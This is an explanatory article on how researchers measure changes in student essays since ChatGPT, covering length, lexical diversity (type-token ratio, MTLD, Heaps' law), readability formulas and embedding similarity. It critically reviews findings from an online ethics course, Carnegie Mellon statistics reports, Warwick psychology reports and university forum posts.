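# Student essays before and after ChatGPT: length, vocabulary, topics and sameness

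## How length, vocabulary and sameness are measured

A common claim is that student essays have become longer and more alike since OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. ChatGPT, like Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, is a language model, a system that produces text from a written instruction. A student can paste in an essay question and get a finished answer in seconds, or ask only for ideas, a translation or a tidier draft. Researchers have since looked for the effects in coursework, university applications and experiments.

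The claim runs three questions together. Did essays get longer? Did the words inside each essay become more or less varied, a property that linguists call lexical diversity? And did different students' essays come to resemble one another? Only a rise in that last resemblance counts as homogenization, and it can happen while the variety inside each essay stays high. Here are two invented essays, one sentence each, on whether a city should ban cars from its centre:

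> Banning cars would clean city air, quiet noisy streets and give children room to play.

> Banning cars would clean city air, calm noisy streets and give children space to play.

Neither writer repeats any of their fifteen words, so each essay is as varied within itself as a text can be. Yet thirteen of the fifteen words match, in the same order. Two essays can also be repetitive but unlike each other. Suppose one reads "Cars are bad. Cars are loud. Cars are dirty." and the other reads "Shops need drivers. Shops need deliveries. Shops need parking." Each repeats its own words, but the two have no word in common and argue opposite sides. A fall in variety within essays is therefore no evidence that essays grew more alike.

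### Length

Length is the simplest of the three to measure. Programs usually count tokens, which are roughly words or punctuation marks, so "Cars are bad." has three words and four tokens. *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers* (Leppänen, Aunimo and colleagues, 2025) counts tokens and sentences in answers from a free online course on the ethics of AI. *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (Lee, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) gives both words and tokens for applications to a selective American university, and the two counts differ by only about 1 percent. Ordinary prose has far more punctuation than that, so the paper's token counts evidently leave most punctuation out. Token counts from different studies may therefore measure different things.

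An average also doesn't show whether all the students changed or only a few. If ten students each write 150 words, and a year later two of them write 400 while the other eight still write 150, the average rises by a third to 200, just as it would if all ten had written 200. The spread of the lengths, which studies usually report as a standard deviation, gives some hint of whether the change was general or limited to a few students.

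Some essays also have a maximum length. The Common Application, a form that many American universities share, asks for 250 to 650 words, so an applicant who would have written 620 words anyway can add only 30.

### Variety inside one essay

The simplest measure of lexical diversity is the type-token ratio:

$$\text{type-token ratio} = \frac{\text{number of distinct words}}{\text{number of all words}}$$

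The two sentences about clean air score 15/15, or 1. The two repetitive essays score 5/9, about 0.56.

However, this ratio falls as a text gets longer, whoever writes it. An opening sentence can easily have no repeated words. By the second page, the writer has used "the", "of" and "because" many times and has had to keep naming the essay's subject.

If a student writes 100 words, 63 of them distinct, the ratio of distinct words to total words is 0.63. Suppose the student then writes another 100 words, again with 63 distinct, but 20 of those already appeared in the first half. The whole text now has 63 + 63 − 20 = 106 distinct words out of 200, a ratio of 0.53. A researcher who compared the short version with the long one would report a clear drop, even though both halves are equally varied and the student's vocabulary has not changed.

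Linguists have a rule of thumb for this, Heaps' law (some call it Herdan's law). If a text has *n* words, the number of distinct words *V* grows roughly as

$$V = K n^{b}, \qquad b < 1$$

where *K* and *b* are constants that depend on the kind of text. The invented student above follows the rule with *K* = 2 and *b* = 0.75. Dividing both sides by *n* gives the type-token ratio:

$$\frac{V}{n} = K n^{b-1}$$

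Since *b* is below 1, the exponent *b* − 1 is negative, so the ratio shrinks as *n* grows. With *b* = 0.75, doubling the length multiplies the ratio by about 0.84. *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora* (2024) gives this derivation and confirms the decline in very large collections of text.

The derivation holds for long texts, but student answers are often short. With *K* = 2, the rule would predict two distinct words in a one-word essay. The fit is imperfect even for ordinary texts, and *Quadratic Term Correction on Heaps' Law* (2025) examines these departures and proposes other curves. For a 150-word essay, the law is a good guide to the direction of the effect but not to its exact size, so plugging in a standard *b* won't show exactly how much of a drop is due to length.

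If essays got longer, as is popularly claimed, their type-token ratio should have fallen for that reason alone. One remedy is to count only the first 100 words of every essay, but this misses any change in the endings. In undergraduate data-analysis reports, for instance, *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (Colando, Franke and colleagues, 2026) found the largest shifts in the first and last fifths of the text.

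Another remedy is the measure of textual lexical diversity, or MTLD. A program goes through the text word by word and keeps a running type-token ratio, which starts at 1 and sinks as words recur. When the ratio reaches 0.72, the program counts one "factor", forgets everything it has seen and starts again at 1 with the next word. A stretch left over at the end counts as part of a factor, in proportion to how far its ratio has sunk: a final ratio of 0.86 is halfway from 1 to 0.72, so it counts as half. The program then does the same from the last word back to the first. If *N* is the number of words and *F* the number of factors in each direction,

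$$\text{MTLD} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{N}{F_{\text{forward}}} + \frac{N}{F_{\text{backward}}}\right)$$

A 200-word essay with 2.5 factors forwards and 2 backwards has an MTLD score of (80 + 100)/2 = 90. This means the essay runs for about 90 words, on average, before repetition lowers the type-token ratio to 0.72. A higher score means a more varied text. In *AI, write an essay for me*, Herbold, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues (2023) chose MTLD over the type-token ratio because their student essays and ChatGPT essays differed in length.

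*PSI-Bench* (2026), a paper on software that imitates patients with depression, sets a minimum of 100 tokens for MTLD because the score is unstable below that. Many answers in an online course are shorter. Specialists also disagree about which measures are unaffected by text length. The moving-average type-token ratio slides a window of, say, 50 words along the text and averages the ratios, and several recent studies recommend it as the only measure free of length effects. Bestgen rejects that conclusion in *Estimating Lexical Diversity Using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)* and prefers HD-D, the average ratio over all samples of a fixed size that could be drawn from the text.

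A toy text of five words, four of them identical, illustrates Bestgen's objection. With a window of three words, the moving average is 0.44 if the odd word comes first and 0.67 if it is in the middle, where all three windows include it, even though only the word order has changed. Bestgen adds that moving averages and MTLD are both local, so they miss repetitions that are far apart. A student who repeats a favorite phrase every 150 words may not score any lower for it. MTLD is still a much safer choice when essays differ in length, but a small change in it is weak evidence of anything.

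### Reading ease and grade level

Studies of student writing often report a readability score next to the vocabulary measures. There are two common ones, and they run in opposite directions:

$$\text{Reading ease} = 206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

$$\text{Grade level} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

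A higher Flesch reading-ease score means an easier text. The Flesch-Kincaid grade level comes from *Derivation of New Readability Formulas* (1975), a report for the US Navy by Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues. It estimates the American school grade at which a reader could follow the text, so a higher value means a harder text. *Classroom AI* (2026), on language models as teachers for particular grades, uses both measures. As *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) points out, both formulas use sentence length and word length and differ only in their coefficients.

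A text averaging 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word has a reading ease of 59.6 and a grade level of 9.9. If the averages rise to 25 words and 1.7 syllables, reading ease falls to 37.6 and grade level rises to 14.2. Both changes mean the text is harder to read, so confusing the two scales can make a harder text seem easier. Readers also need to know which formula produced a score, because 13 indicates very difficult prose for university graduates on the reading-ease scale but first-year college level on the grade-level scale. Lee and colleagues subtract reading ease from 1, so their "complexity" score rises with difficulty.

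Neither formula measures how varied the words are, whether the argument makes sense, or whether other students wrote the same thing.

### Similarity between essays

Researchers measure whether essays grew more alike by comparing them with one another. Counting shared words works for the two sentences about clean air, but it would miss the similarity if a third student wrote "Outlawing automobiles would purify the urban atmosphere". Most researchers therefore turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents the text's meaning. A program produces these lists so that texts with similar meanings have lists that are close together.

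The usual score for closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings *a* and *b*,

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The numerator is found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. If each list is pictured as an arrow in space, the denominator is the product of the arrows' lengths, so only their directions affect the score. A score of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

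Suppose, for simplicity, that an embedding has only two numbers. In 2021, three students write essays with the embeddings A = (1, 0), B = (0.8, 0.6) and C = (0, 1). In 2024, three other students write essays with the embeddings A = (0.96, 0.28), B = (0.8, 0.6) and C = (0.6, 0.8). All six embeddings have length 1, so we only need to calculate the top line of the formula. For A and B in 2021, it gives 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.80.

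| Pair | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| A and C | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| B and C | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.90 |

The average pairwise similarity has nearly doubled, which is homogenization in the strict sense. The other two essays have moved towards Essay B, which is in the same place both times.

Essays that answer the same question resemble each other even without ChatGPT, so their average similarity means little until it is compared over time. That comparison requires the questions to stay the same. If a teacher offers four topics one year and only one the next, average similarity will jump even if no student uses ChatGPT. Length may also raise similarity, since two long answers to one question have more chances to make the same standard points. A thousand essays make 499,500 pairs but come from only a thousand writers, so a significance test that treats every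 pair as a separate observation will greatly understate the uncertainty.

Topic models, which sort the words of many texts into recurring themes, give a coarser comparison of content. The frequency of marker words, such as "delve" and "crucial", that language models use more often than people did before 2022 is easy to mistake for a measure of sameness. Leppänen and colleagues divide the number of times such a word occurs in each essay by the essay's length, then average over all essays. A sudden rise is good evidence that language models have influenced the students' writing in some way. But replacing "important" with "crucial" doesn't change how varied an essay's vocabulary is, and sharing one adjective hardly makes two essays alike.

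The other approach compares student writing with text from language models. Colando and colleagues use 67 features of style, including average word length and how often the past tense appears, to test whether student reports have moved towards text from four models. Such a shift would not necessarily make the students' writing more alike. It would if every student moved all the way to one fixed point, but not if only the average moved and the students stayed as scattered around it as before.

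### When group averages converge

When a study compares groups, their averages can also converge without the individuals in either group becoming more alike. For example, two groups of three applicants might be scored on a measure such as MTLD. In 2020 the first group scores 80, 100 and 120, and the second scores 60, 80 and 100, so the averages are 100 and 80. By 2024 the first group's scores haven't changed, and the second group also scores 80, 100 and 120. Both averages are now 100, but the applicants within each group are as far apart as they were in 2020. The averages would also be equal if the second group had scored 40, 100 and 160, even though its applicants would then be further apart than before.

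Conversely, each group could settle on its own template, so that its members write nearly the same essay while the groups' averages stay 20 points apart.

Lee and colleagues track average scores for applicants with and without a fee waiver, which they use as a sign of family income. The averages converge by 2024, which they call "a homogenization of writing styles across socioeconomic backgrounds". That may be a fair description of a narrowing gap between groups, but it is very weak evidence that applicants' essays became more alike. Among the 2024 essays in which the researchers' method detected some AI use, the two groups' MTLD averages still differed by about 5 points, while the standard deviation within each group was about 20. Those figures imply that closing the gap completely would remove only about 1 percent of the total variance. Overlapping confidence bands on a chart of the averages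 don't show that essays became more alike either, because they describe uncertainty about the averages. With thousands of essays in a group, the bands can be very narrow even when individual essays differ enormously.

A simpler objection is also that two essays can have the same score but nothing else in common, like the repetitive pair about dirty cars and shops.

### What a before-and-after comparison can show

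Much of the evidence from real students comes from researchers comparing texts written before ChatGPT's release with texts written after it, without knowing who used ChatGPT. These comparisons can show that writing changed, by how much, and roughly when, but the cause is much harder to establish. A major strength is that they use essays students wrote for their own purposes, with a grade or a university place at stake.

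Researchers also have to judge where to divide "before" from "after". Lee and colleagues count applications due on January 1, 2023 as "before", because ChatGPT was then one month old and often hard to access. Leppänen and colleagues exclude the first year after the release and compare the periods before and after that year. Colando and colleagues treat 2023 as a transition year and have no reports from that autumn, because the instructor neglected to collect the files.

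The study avoids the common problem of prompts changing over time, because students chose among the same four datasets and instructions in every semester from 2021 to 2025. Students could refuse to have their reports used for research, which could bias the comparison if the heaviest users of ChatGPT were the most likely to refuse. The researchers obtained 88 percent of the submitted reports from 2021 and 2022 and 89 percent of those from 2024 and 2025, so there was no large rise in refusals, but the kinds of students who refused may have changed.

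Leppänen and colleagues have no demographic data on the participants in their course, which is free and open to anyone in the world, so they cannot easily tell whether the mix of students changed. If more fluent writers of English happened to sign up after 2022, the answers would have grown longer even if nobody used a language model. The researchers say they cannot rule out a coincidence. The pandemic could also have affected the results, since the "before" years in these studies are mostly 2020 to 2022, and students whose schools had closed may be an unusual baseline. American admissions policies changed too. Many universities had stopped requiring standardized tests, and in 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, which may have given applicants a new reason to write about their background.

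Trends that began before ChatGPT's release can be mistaken for its effects. If essays had been growing by five words a year since 2018, they would be fifteen words longer in 2024 than in 2021 even without ChatGPT. To guard against this error, researchers can measure essays at several points before the release and look for a sudden change in the trend. Slow changes in schooling or enrolment could explain a gradual rise, but a sharp jump within a few months, under unchanged prompts, is much harder to explain that way.

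The period "after ChatGPT" also covers different conditions, because the models changed quickly. Students in a 2023 cohort had quite different tools available from those in a 2025 cohort. As early as spring 2023, Herbold and colleagues found that the older of two ChatGPT versions wrote less varied essays than students did, while the newer version wrote more varied ones.

The biggest limit is that nobody knows which essays students wrote or edited with a language model. If the average essay grew by 40 words, every student could have added 40, or a fifth of them could have added 200 and the rest none. Surveys of AI use help a little. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports that the share of UK undergraduates who used AI in at least one way rose from 66 percent in 2024 to 92 percent in 2025 and 95 percent in 2026. The latest figure comes from a poll of 1,054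 full-time students in December 2025, with a margin of error of about 3 points, so the rise from 2025 to 2026 could be noise. The larger rise from 2024 to 2025 coincides with a change of pollster.

That 95 percent covers use for any purpose, including hobbies and paid work, and counts tools such as Google Translate. In a separate question about assessed work, 94 percent of students said they had used generative AI in some way. The most common use was to have a concept explained (61 percent). A quarter had edited AI-generated text before including it in their work, and 12 percent had included AI text directly, up from 8 percent in 2025 and 3 percent in 2024. The figures for including AI text may well be too low, because students were reporting something that can get them into trouble.

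Hossain and Nawmi (2026) argue in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* that AI use is now so common that dividing students into users and non-users is no longer useful. A student who asks for an explanation of a theory and then writes alone counts as a user, and so does one who submits the AI's answer unchanged. Leppänen and colleagues raise the possibility that AI also influences essays indirectly, because students who learn English with the help of language models may pick up words the models use often and then use them in essays they write without AI.

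## Essays in a free online course, 2020 to 2024

The University of Helsinki's *Ethics of AI* is a free online course open to anyone. Its seven chapters cover subjects such as accountability, transparency and human rights. Participants work at their own pace and answer set questions in short essays, which other participants review. Leppänen and colleagues collected 56,878 English essays that 3,582 participants wrote between late 2020 and 2024, during which the questions stayed the same. They compared essays written before ChatGPT's release with those written from December 2023 onwards, leaving out the year in between.

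People can start the course at any time, so essays arrive all year round, and the researchers could see roughly which month the writing changed. The course also involves a lot of writing, with nearly 16 essays per participant in the data. Under the rules in the University of Helsinki's *How to study*, participants must complete 90 percent of the assignments and have 80 percent accepted to get a free certificate and, if they enrol at the Open University, two European study credits. Someone who mainly wants the certificate could therefore save a fair amount of work by letting a language model write the essays.

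| Average per essay | Up to November 2022 | From December 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 150.5 | 230.1 | +53% |
| Standard deviation of length | 104.3 | 171.0 | +64% |
| Sentences | 6.85 | 9.76 | +42% |
| Type-token ratio | 0.617 | 0.577 | −6% |
| Reported reading ease | 12.70 | 15.31 | +21% |

### Longer essays, and more uneven ones

The average essay gained about 80 tokens. Most of that came from extra sentences, about three per essay, while the average sentence stayed close to 25 tokens. (Dividing the average length by the average number of sentences gives 22 tokens before and 23.6 after. Those figures are lower because essays with many sentences count for more in them.)

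Average essay length jumped around March 2023, about three months after ChatGPT came out. That same month, OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model, at first only to paying ChatGPT users, and Anthropic released Claude. The data can't show which tool, if any single one, was responsible. Slow changes in schooling or in people's English can't easily explain such a jump. A large class signing up together could also have caused one, but the effect would have faded once the class finished, and Leppänen and colleagues describe the increase as persistent.

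The course's subject makes the increase in length harder to interpret. ChatGPT was the biggest AI story in years, so a participant in 2024 had more to say about the ethics of AI than one in 2021, and people may have signed up for different reasons. Either change could have lengthened the essays even if nobody used a language model. It is less clear why either would make the average essay 50% longer, or why the increase would start so abruptly.

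Essay lengths became less uniform, even relative to the higher average. Their standard deviation rose from 104.3 to 171.0 tokens, which hints that some participants changed more than others. It would have stayed at 104.3 if every participant had written 80 tokens more, and risen to about 160 if everyone had written 53 percent more.

That is what one would expect if some participants changed a lot and others hardly at all. The published average and spread would result if 74 percent of the later essays were just like the earlier ones and the other 26 percent averaged 460 tokens with the old standard deviation. They would also result if half the essays were like the earlier ones and the other half averaged 310 tokens with a standard deviation of 187. Many other mixtures would fit too, so the share of essays that changed can't be worked out from the average and spread alone.

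Some of the spread also comes from differences between assignments, since some questions invite longer answers. If language models helped more people reach the later chapters, the average would cover a different mix of questions, even though the questions themselves stayed the same.

### Did the vocabulary shrink?

The type-token ratio fell from 0.617 to 0.577, and Leppänen and colleagues conclude that the essays show "smaller variability in vocabulary". But the essays had also grown by half, and this ratio falls as any text gets longer. To tell whether vocabulary became less varied, we need to know how far the ratio would have fallen from the added length alone.

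The paper doesn't give this calculation, but a rough version is possible from its averages. Under Heaps' law, with the exponent *b* from the previous section,

$$\frac{\text{later ratio}}{\text{earlier ratio}} = \left(\frac{230.1}{150.5}\right)^{b-1}$$

With *b* = 0.8, the right-hand side is 1.529 to the power of −0.2, or 0.919. Multiplying 0.617 by 0.919 gives a predicted ratio of 0.567. The actual ratio was 0.577, so it fell slightly less than expected from the extra length.

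The average essay had roughly 93 distinct words before ChatGPT (0.617 × 150.5) and 133 afterward, so the 80 extra tokens added about 40 distinct words. The rule predicts about 38 if the earlier writers had continued for another 80 tokens.

The answer depends on *b*, of course:

| Value of *b* | Later ratio predicted from length alone |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.555 |
| 0.80 | 0.567 |
| 0.85 | 0.579 |
| 0.90 | 0.591 |

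Length explains the whole fall if *b* is about 0.84 or lower. If *b* were 0.9, length would explain only about two thirds of it, leaving a small real decline.

Which value suits essays this short? *Quadratic Term Correction on Heaps' Law* fits a curve to 20 books, among them *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and *War and Peace*, in which the exponent can change with length:

$$\ln V = c + \alpha \ln n + \beta (\ln n)^2$$

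Here *V* is again the number of distinct words and *n* the number of all words. The slope of this curve at a given length plays the part of *b*:

$$b = \alpha + 2\beta \ln n$$

The paper fits each book in two ways. The median values are α = 1.09 and β = −0.025 with one method, and α = 1.03 and β = −0.021 with the other. At 186 tokens, midway between the two average essay lengths on a logarithmic scale, these values give a *b* of about 0.83 and 0.81. The predicted type-token ratios are 0.574 and 0.569, both still a little below the actual one.

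These are only approximate, since novels and treatises aren't student answers, and curves fitted to whole books may be off at the length of a paragraph or two. The exponent also depends on the estimation method. For *War and Peace* alone, fitting the simple version of the law gives 0.76 if every stretch of text counts equally and 0.66 if every length does.

The calculation also makes a second approximation by treating every essay as if it had the average length, whereas the published ratio is an average over short and long essays. Very short essays have high ratios, so a wider spread of lengths raises the average a bit. If the lengths follow a lognormal distribution (many short essays and a long tail of long ones), allowing for the wider spread raises the prediction for *b* = 0.8 from 0.567 to about 0.570, which is still below 0.577.

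So the fall in the type-token ratio is not evidence that participants' vocabulary became less varied. The gap between 0.570 and 0.577 is also far too small to show that it became more varied, given how uncertain *b* is. Vocabulary within the essays may have become slightly narrower, slightly richer or neither.

A measure less sensitive to length would answer the question much better. Zenker and Kyle (2021) cut 4,542 argumentative essays by learners of English into pieces of 50 to 200 words, roughly the range relevant here, and tested nine measures of lexical diversity on them. The type-token ratio was among the three least reliable, and the moving average was the most reliable. Changing what counts as a distinct word doesn't solve the problem. Bestgen argues in *Measuring Lexical Diversity in Texts* that researchers need a measure insensitive to length whether they count "train" and "trained"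 as one word or two.

Leppänen and colleagues note that earlier research found lower type-token ratios in text from language models than in human writing, which would fit a rise in AI-written answers. But other studies found that models tend to write longer texts than people do, and this may partly explain the lower ratios. Colando and colleagues, however, list greater lexical diversity among the features that earlier researchers found in AI text. So even if many participants did submit generated answers, it isn't obvious whether their vocabulary should have become more or less varied.

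### Easier or harder to read?

The paper also reports that average Flesch reading ease rose from 12.70 to 15.31, and concludes that the essays became less complex. A higher score does mean easier text, but both scores are extremely low for student essays.

One can check by solving the formula for word length. With 25 words per sentence, a reading ease of 12.70 requires

$$\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} = \frac{206.835 - 1.015 \times 25 - 12.70}{84.6} \approx 1.99$$

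That is an average of two syllables per word, including words like "the", "of" and "is". Such a high average is possible, since essays about AI ethics contain some very long words, such as "accountability" and "discrimination", but it would be remarkable across tens of thousands of short answers by members of the public. A few essays without full stops can't explain it, because the formula is linear, so the average score depends only on the average sentence length and the average syllables per word. If some of the 25 tokens are punctuation marks, the sentences have fewer than 25 words and the words must average more than two syllables.

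The same numbers look much more ordinary as Flesch-Kincaid grade levels. With 25-word sentences, a grade level of 12.70 requires 1.57 syllables per word, and 15.31 requires 1.79. If they are grade levels, the essays would have moved from about the end of American high school to the later years of college, and their true reading ease would have fallen from about 49 to about 30. The essays would then have become harder to read, which is the reverse of the published finding.

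That is an inference from the numbers, and there is an argument against it. With sentence length flat, it would mean that the average rose from 1.57 to 1.79 syllables per word, which is a large shift, especially if many participants kept writing as before. If the scores are reading ease scores, they imply hardly any change in word length.

Other evidence favours the grade-level interpretation. Colando and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models use longer words than people do, and more nouns built from verbs or adjectives, such as "flexibility" from "flexible". *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays* (2025) recorded which words students wrote and which they pasted in from ChatGPT. Students who had ChatGPT write large portions of their essays produced significantly more complex text than the others on both of the study's readability measures.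 Students who used ChatGPT at all generally wrote longer essays. If more of the Helsinki participants began pasting in generated text, their essays would probably be harder to read.

*Emergence of LLMs* (Leppänen, Aunimo and colleagues, 2025), a shorter version of the Helsinki paper, came out in the proceedings of an education conference in July 2025. Its abstract reports "notable changes" in length and style but doesn't mention readability, so it neither repeats nor corrects the claim that the essays became easier to read. A mix-up of the two scales seems the most likely explanation, and the claim shouldn't count as evidence until someone recalculates the scores from the essays.

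### "Delve", "foster" and "important"

The marker words rose much more sharply than anything else in the data. "Delve" became 10.45 times as frequent and "foster" 10.84 times, while "important" did not change significantly.

The extra length can't have caused this increase, because the researchers divided each essay's count of these words by its length. The increase per essay would be even larger, since an essay that is 53 percent longer and uses "delve" at 10.45 times the old rate would contain it about 16 times as often.

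The use of "important" stayed flat, though one might expect it to rise too if participants had just become more emphatic or more formal. Instead, words that language models are known to favour became more common. The questions had not changed, so it is difficult to explain the sudden rise of "delve" except by participants using language models.

A rare word can become ten times as common without most essays changing. In an invented example where the share of essays using "delve" rises from one in 500 to one in 50, 98 percent of the later essays still don't contain it. The word also doesn't indicate whether ChatGPT wrote an essay from scratch or only corrected it, since it can add "delve" in either case. An essay without such words may still have involved AI. Colando and colleagues mention British psychology students whose use of several marker words rose sharply and then fell again in 2025,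 possibly because they were trying to hide the AI's involvement.

### Did the essays become more alike?

Leppänen and colleagues did not measure similarity between essays, so we can't tell from their study whether participants' answers became more alike. They used topic models and found no meaningful change in broad themes, but this method did not compare essays with one another. Their data would suit such a comparison well, because it includes thousands of answers to identical questions from before and after ChatGPT's release.

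The paper's closest comment on sameness is that some terminology "seems to be standardizing". For example, "recommendation system" became about four times as frequent, while "recommender system" fell to 15% of its earlier level. One name appears to be replacing the other, and participants who would once have used different terms may now use the same one.

The other example is weaker. "Intellectual property" more than tripled in frequency while "copyright" barely moved. Of all the mentions of either term, about 67 percent were "copyright" before and about 62 percent were "intellectual property" afterwards. The favourite changed, but the split between the two stayed about as even as it had been. If one picks two mentions at random, the chance that they use the same term goes from roughly 56 percent to 53 percent, so on this pair participants' wording became no more uniform. (The two aren't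 really synonyms anyway, since copyright is only one kind of intellectual property.)

### Generated or translated

Leppänen and colleagues argue, based on the overall pattern, that a "meaningful proportion" of participants had begun to submit answers that were at least partly AI-generated.

The researchers also consider a more innocent explanation. The course is in English but open to the whole world, so participants might write an answer in their own language and have a model translate it. That could account for the marker words, because the model would choose the English vocabulary. The researchers think it explains the length less well, because a translation keeps the content of the original and has no obvious reason to be three sentences longer, whereas a model that writes the answer itself readily produces a longer one.

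This argument is reasonable but has a gap. People tend to write more freely in their first language, so someone who once struggled to write 120 words in English might write the equivalent of 200 in Finnish or Spanish and have a model translate them. But free machine translation had existed for many years before ChatGPT, and participants could have used it this way in 2021. A sudden jump in 2023 fits better with something that had only just become possible.

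A participant can also write a rough draft and ask the model to expand it, or supply three points and have the model turn them into paragraphs. Both would lengthen the essay and add marker words, so averages can't separate these essays from answers that the model wrote alone. The researchers' conclusion that whole answers were "likely more often" generated than translated is plausible, but the data don't establish how often either happened.

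The paper also connects the results with "metacognitive laziness", the idea that learners leave AI to do the planning and checking they would otherwise do themselves. However, length and word frequencies don't measure effort or learning. A participant who thought hard about a question and then had a model write up the answer would look the same in these data as one who never read the question.

Leppänen and colleagues caution against extending their results to all university teaching. They suggest that a free online course may be more prone to AI-generated answers than courses that count towards a degree, where universities can also more easily hold supervised exams.

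## Graded coursework at universities

University students have more at stake than people taking a free online course, because their work counts towards a degree and submitting a model's text as their own can bring a misconduct charge. Three large collections of university students' work cover the periods before and after ChatGPT's release, but the assignments differ a lot between them.

The longest record comes from the psychology department of the University of Warwick in England. In *Style, Sentiment, and Quality of Undergraduate Writing in the AI Era*, Mak and Walasek (2025) analysed 4,820 research reports that 2,000 undergraduates wrote between 2016 and 2025. About six years of this work predates ChatGPT, so the researchers could extend the earlier trends forward and see whether later reports departed from them. They registered their main analyses in advance, so they couldn't pick whichever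 measures gave the most striking result.

Colando and colleagues studied 1,619 reports from an introductory statistics course at Carnegie Mellon University. Halfway through the semester, each student picks one of four datasets (bike sharing, New York housing, court cases or article sharing on social media), fits a regression model to it and writes up the results.

*Whose ChatGPT?* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) covers by far the most texts, with 1,140,328 posts by 16,791 students in 2,391 courses at a public American university. Students wrote the posts in online discussion forums for graded assignments. About 40 percent of the posts were for assignments where the typical answer was 100 words or shorter. The data run from autumn 2021 to March 2024, when language models were much weaker than they are now.

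### Length

Colando and colleagues don't analyse length, but they list the number of reports and tokens for each semester. Dividing tokens by reports gives the average length.

| Semester | Reports | Average tokens per report |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2021 | 206 | 1,704 |
| Autumn 2021 | 145 | 1,800 |
| Spring 2022 | 170 | 1,815 |
| Autumn 2022 | 170 | 1,843 |
| Spring 2023 | 170 | 1,772 |
| Spring 2024 | 178 | 1,930 |
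| Autumn 2024 | 187 | 1,910 |
| Spring 2025 | 187 | 1,743 |
| Autumn 2025 | 206 | 1,881 |

The 691 reports from 2021 and 2022 average 1,785 tokens. The 758 from 2024 and 2025 average 1,866, which is 4.5 percent more.

ChatGPT probably had little to do with the increase in length. The average had already risen by 139 tokens between spring 2021 and autumn 2022, and even the last of those reports were due before ChatGPT came out. A straight line through the four early semesters would put the later reports at about 2,050 tokens, well above their actual average. Four points are too few for a reliable forecast, and most of the rise is a single step in 2021. But if we leave out spring 2021, when the pandemic was still disrupting teaching, the before-and-after difference shrinks to 46 tokens, or 2.5 percent.

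The average length also varies from semester to semester. Between autumn 2024 and spring 2025 it fell by 167 tokens, twice the overall rise after ChatGPT, to below the average for three of the four semesters before ChatGPT. The totals also don't show how much length varied within a semester, so a small number of much longer reports could account for the rise.

The other two collections provide less evidence about length. The Warwick reports contain 17 million words, or about 3,500 each, but a single average over ten years can't show whether length changed. Mak and Walasek don't list length among the measures in their abstract.

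The forum posts studied by Yu and colleagues probably grew only a little in length, if at all. The study used word counts only to pick out assignments with longer answers, but it also measured the number of clauses, which rose by 0.09 standard deviations by the winter of 2023–24. If Yu and colleagues counted the clauses in each whole post, this number should grow roughly in step with length. The online essays in Helsinki gained about three quarters of a standard deviation in length, and similar growth in the posts should have produced a far larger rise in clauses.

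### More varied words, harder text

At Warwick, the vocabulary within individual reports became more diverse and sophisticated after ChatGPT's release, and lexical density (the share of words that carry content rather than grammar) rose. Mak and Walasek also found that the reports became more formal than expected from earlier trends. Their abstract doesn't give the size of these changes.

Longer reports can't easily explain the rise in diversity. If the researchers used a ratio that falls as texts get longer, the added length would have made the increase look smaller. *Positive & Polished*, a University of Warwick press summary from December 2025, says these features normally take many years of writing experience to develop, which is a reason to doubt that the students had simply become better writers. Grades also didn't rise, and when the researchers had GPT models rewrite older reports,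 the style shifted in the same direction as in the later student reports.

The tone of the reports also became more positive, whatever their topic and whether or not their results were statistically significant. An increase in significant results, which might well make students sound more enthusiastic, therefore can't explain the change.

Yu and colleagues found more varied vocabulary too, on a different kind of writing. They describe their results as improvements in "writing quality", but no person rated the posts. A program calculated seven measures, which the researchers combined into three scores:

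| Score | Measures that go into it |
|---|---|
| Readability | Flesch-Kincaid grade level, Automated Readability Index, Dale-Chall formula |
| Lexical diversity | MTLD, corrected type-token ratio |
| Syntactic complexity | Depth of the sentence's grammatical tree, number of clauses |

The researchers expressed each measure in standard deviations from its average, then averaged the results within each row. To guard against a changing mix of students, they compared each student's work before and after ChatGPT's release, using only students who had posted in both periods. They also adjusted for the course, the subject of the assignment and the student's year of study.

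| Change from before ChatGPT, in standard deviations | January to June 2023 | October 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | 0.009 | 0.162 |
| Lexical diversity | 0.037 | 0.129 |
| Syntactic complexity | 0.039 | 0.086 |

These are small changes. If the scores follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.129 moves the average post from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The two measures of lexical diversity also behave differently as texts grow. The corrected type-token ratio divides the number of distinct words *V* by the square root of twice the length:

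$$\text{CTTR} = \frac{V}{\sqrt{2n}}$$

This overcorrects. Under Heaps' law with *b* = 0.8, a text that grows by half scores about 13 percent higher, even if the student's vocabulary is exactly as rich as before. MTLD is much less sensitive to length, and it rose by 0.132 standard deviations, so the increase in variety was probably real. (MTLD is unstable in very short posts, but much of that noise should average out over a million of them.)

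The reported improvement in readability means that the posts became harder to read. All three formulas in the score give higher numbers to harder texts, and the researchers apparently didn't reverse the sign, since the individual rises of 0.088, 0.114 and 0.283 have a plain average of 0.162. The largest rise was in the Dale-Chall formula, which relies on a list of "difficult" words, so word choice seems to have changed more than sentence length.

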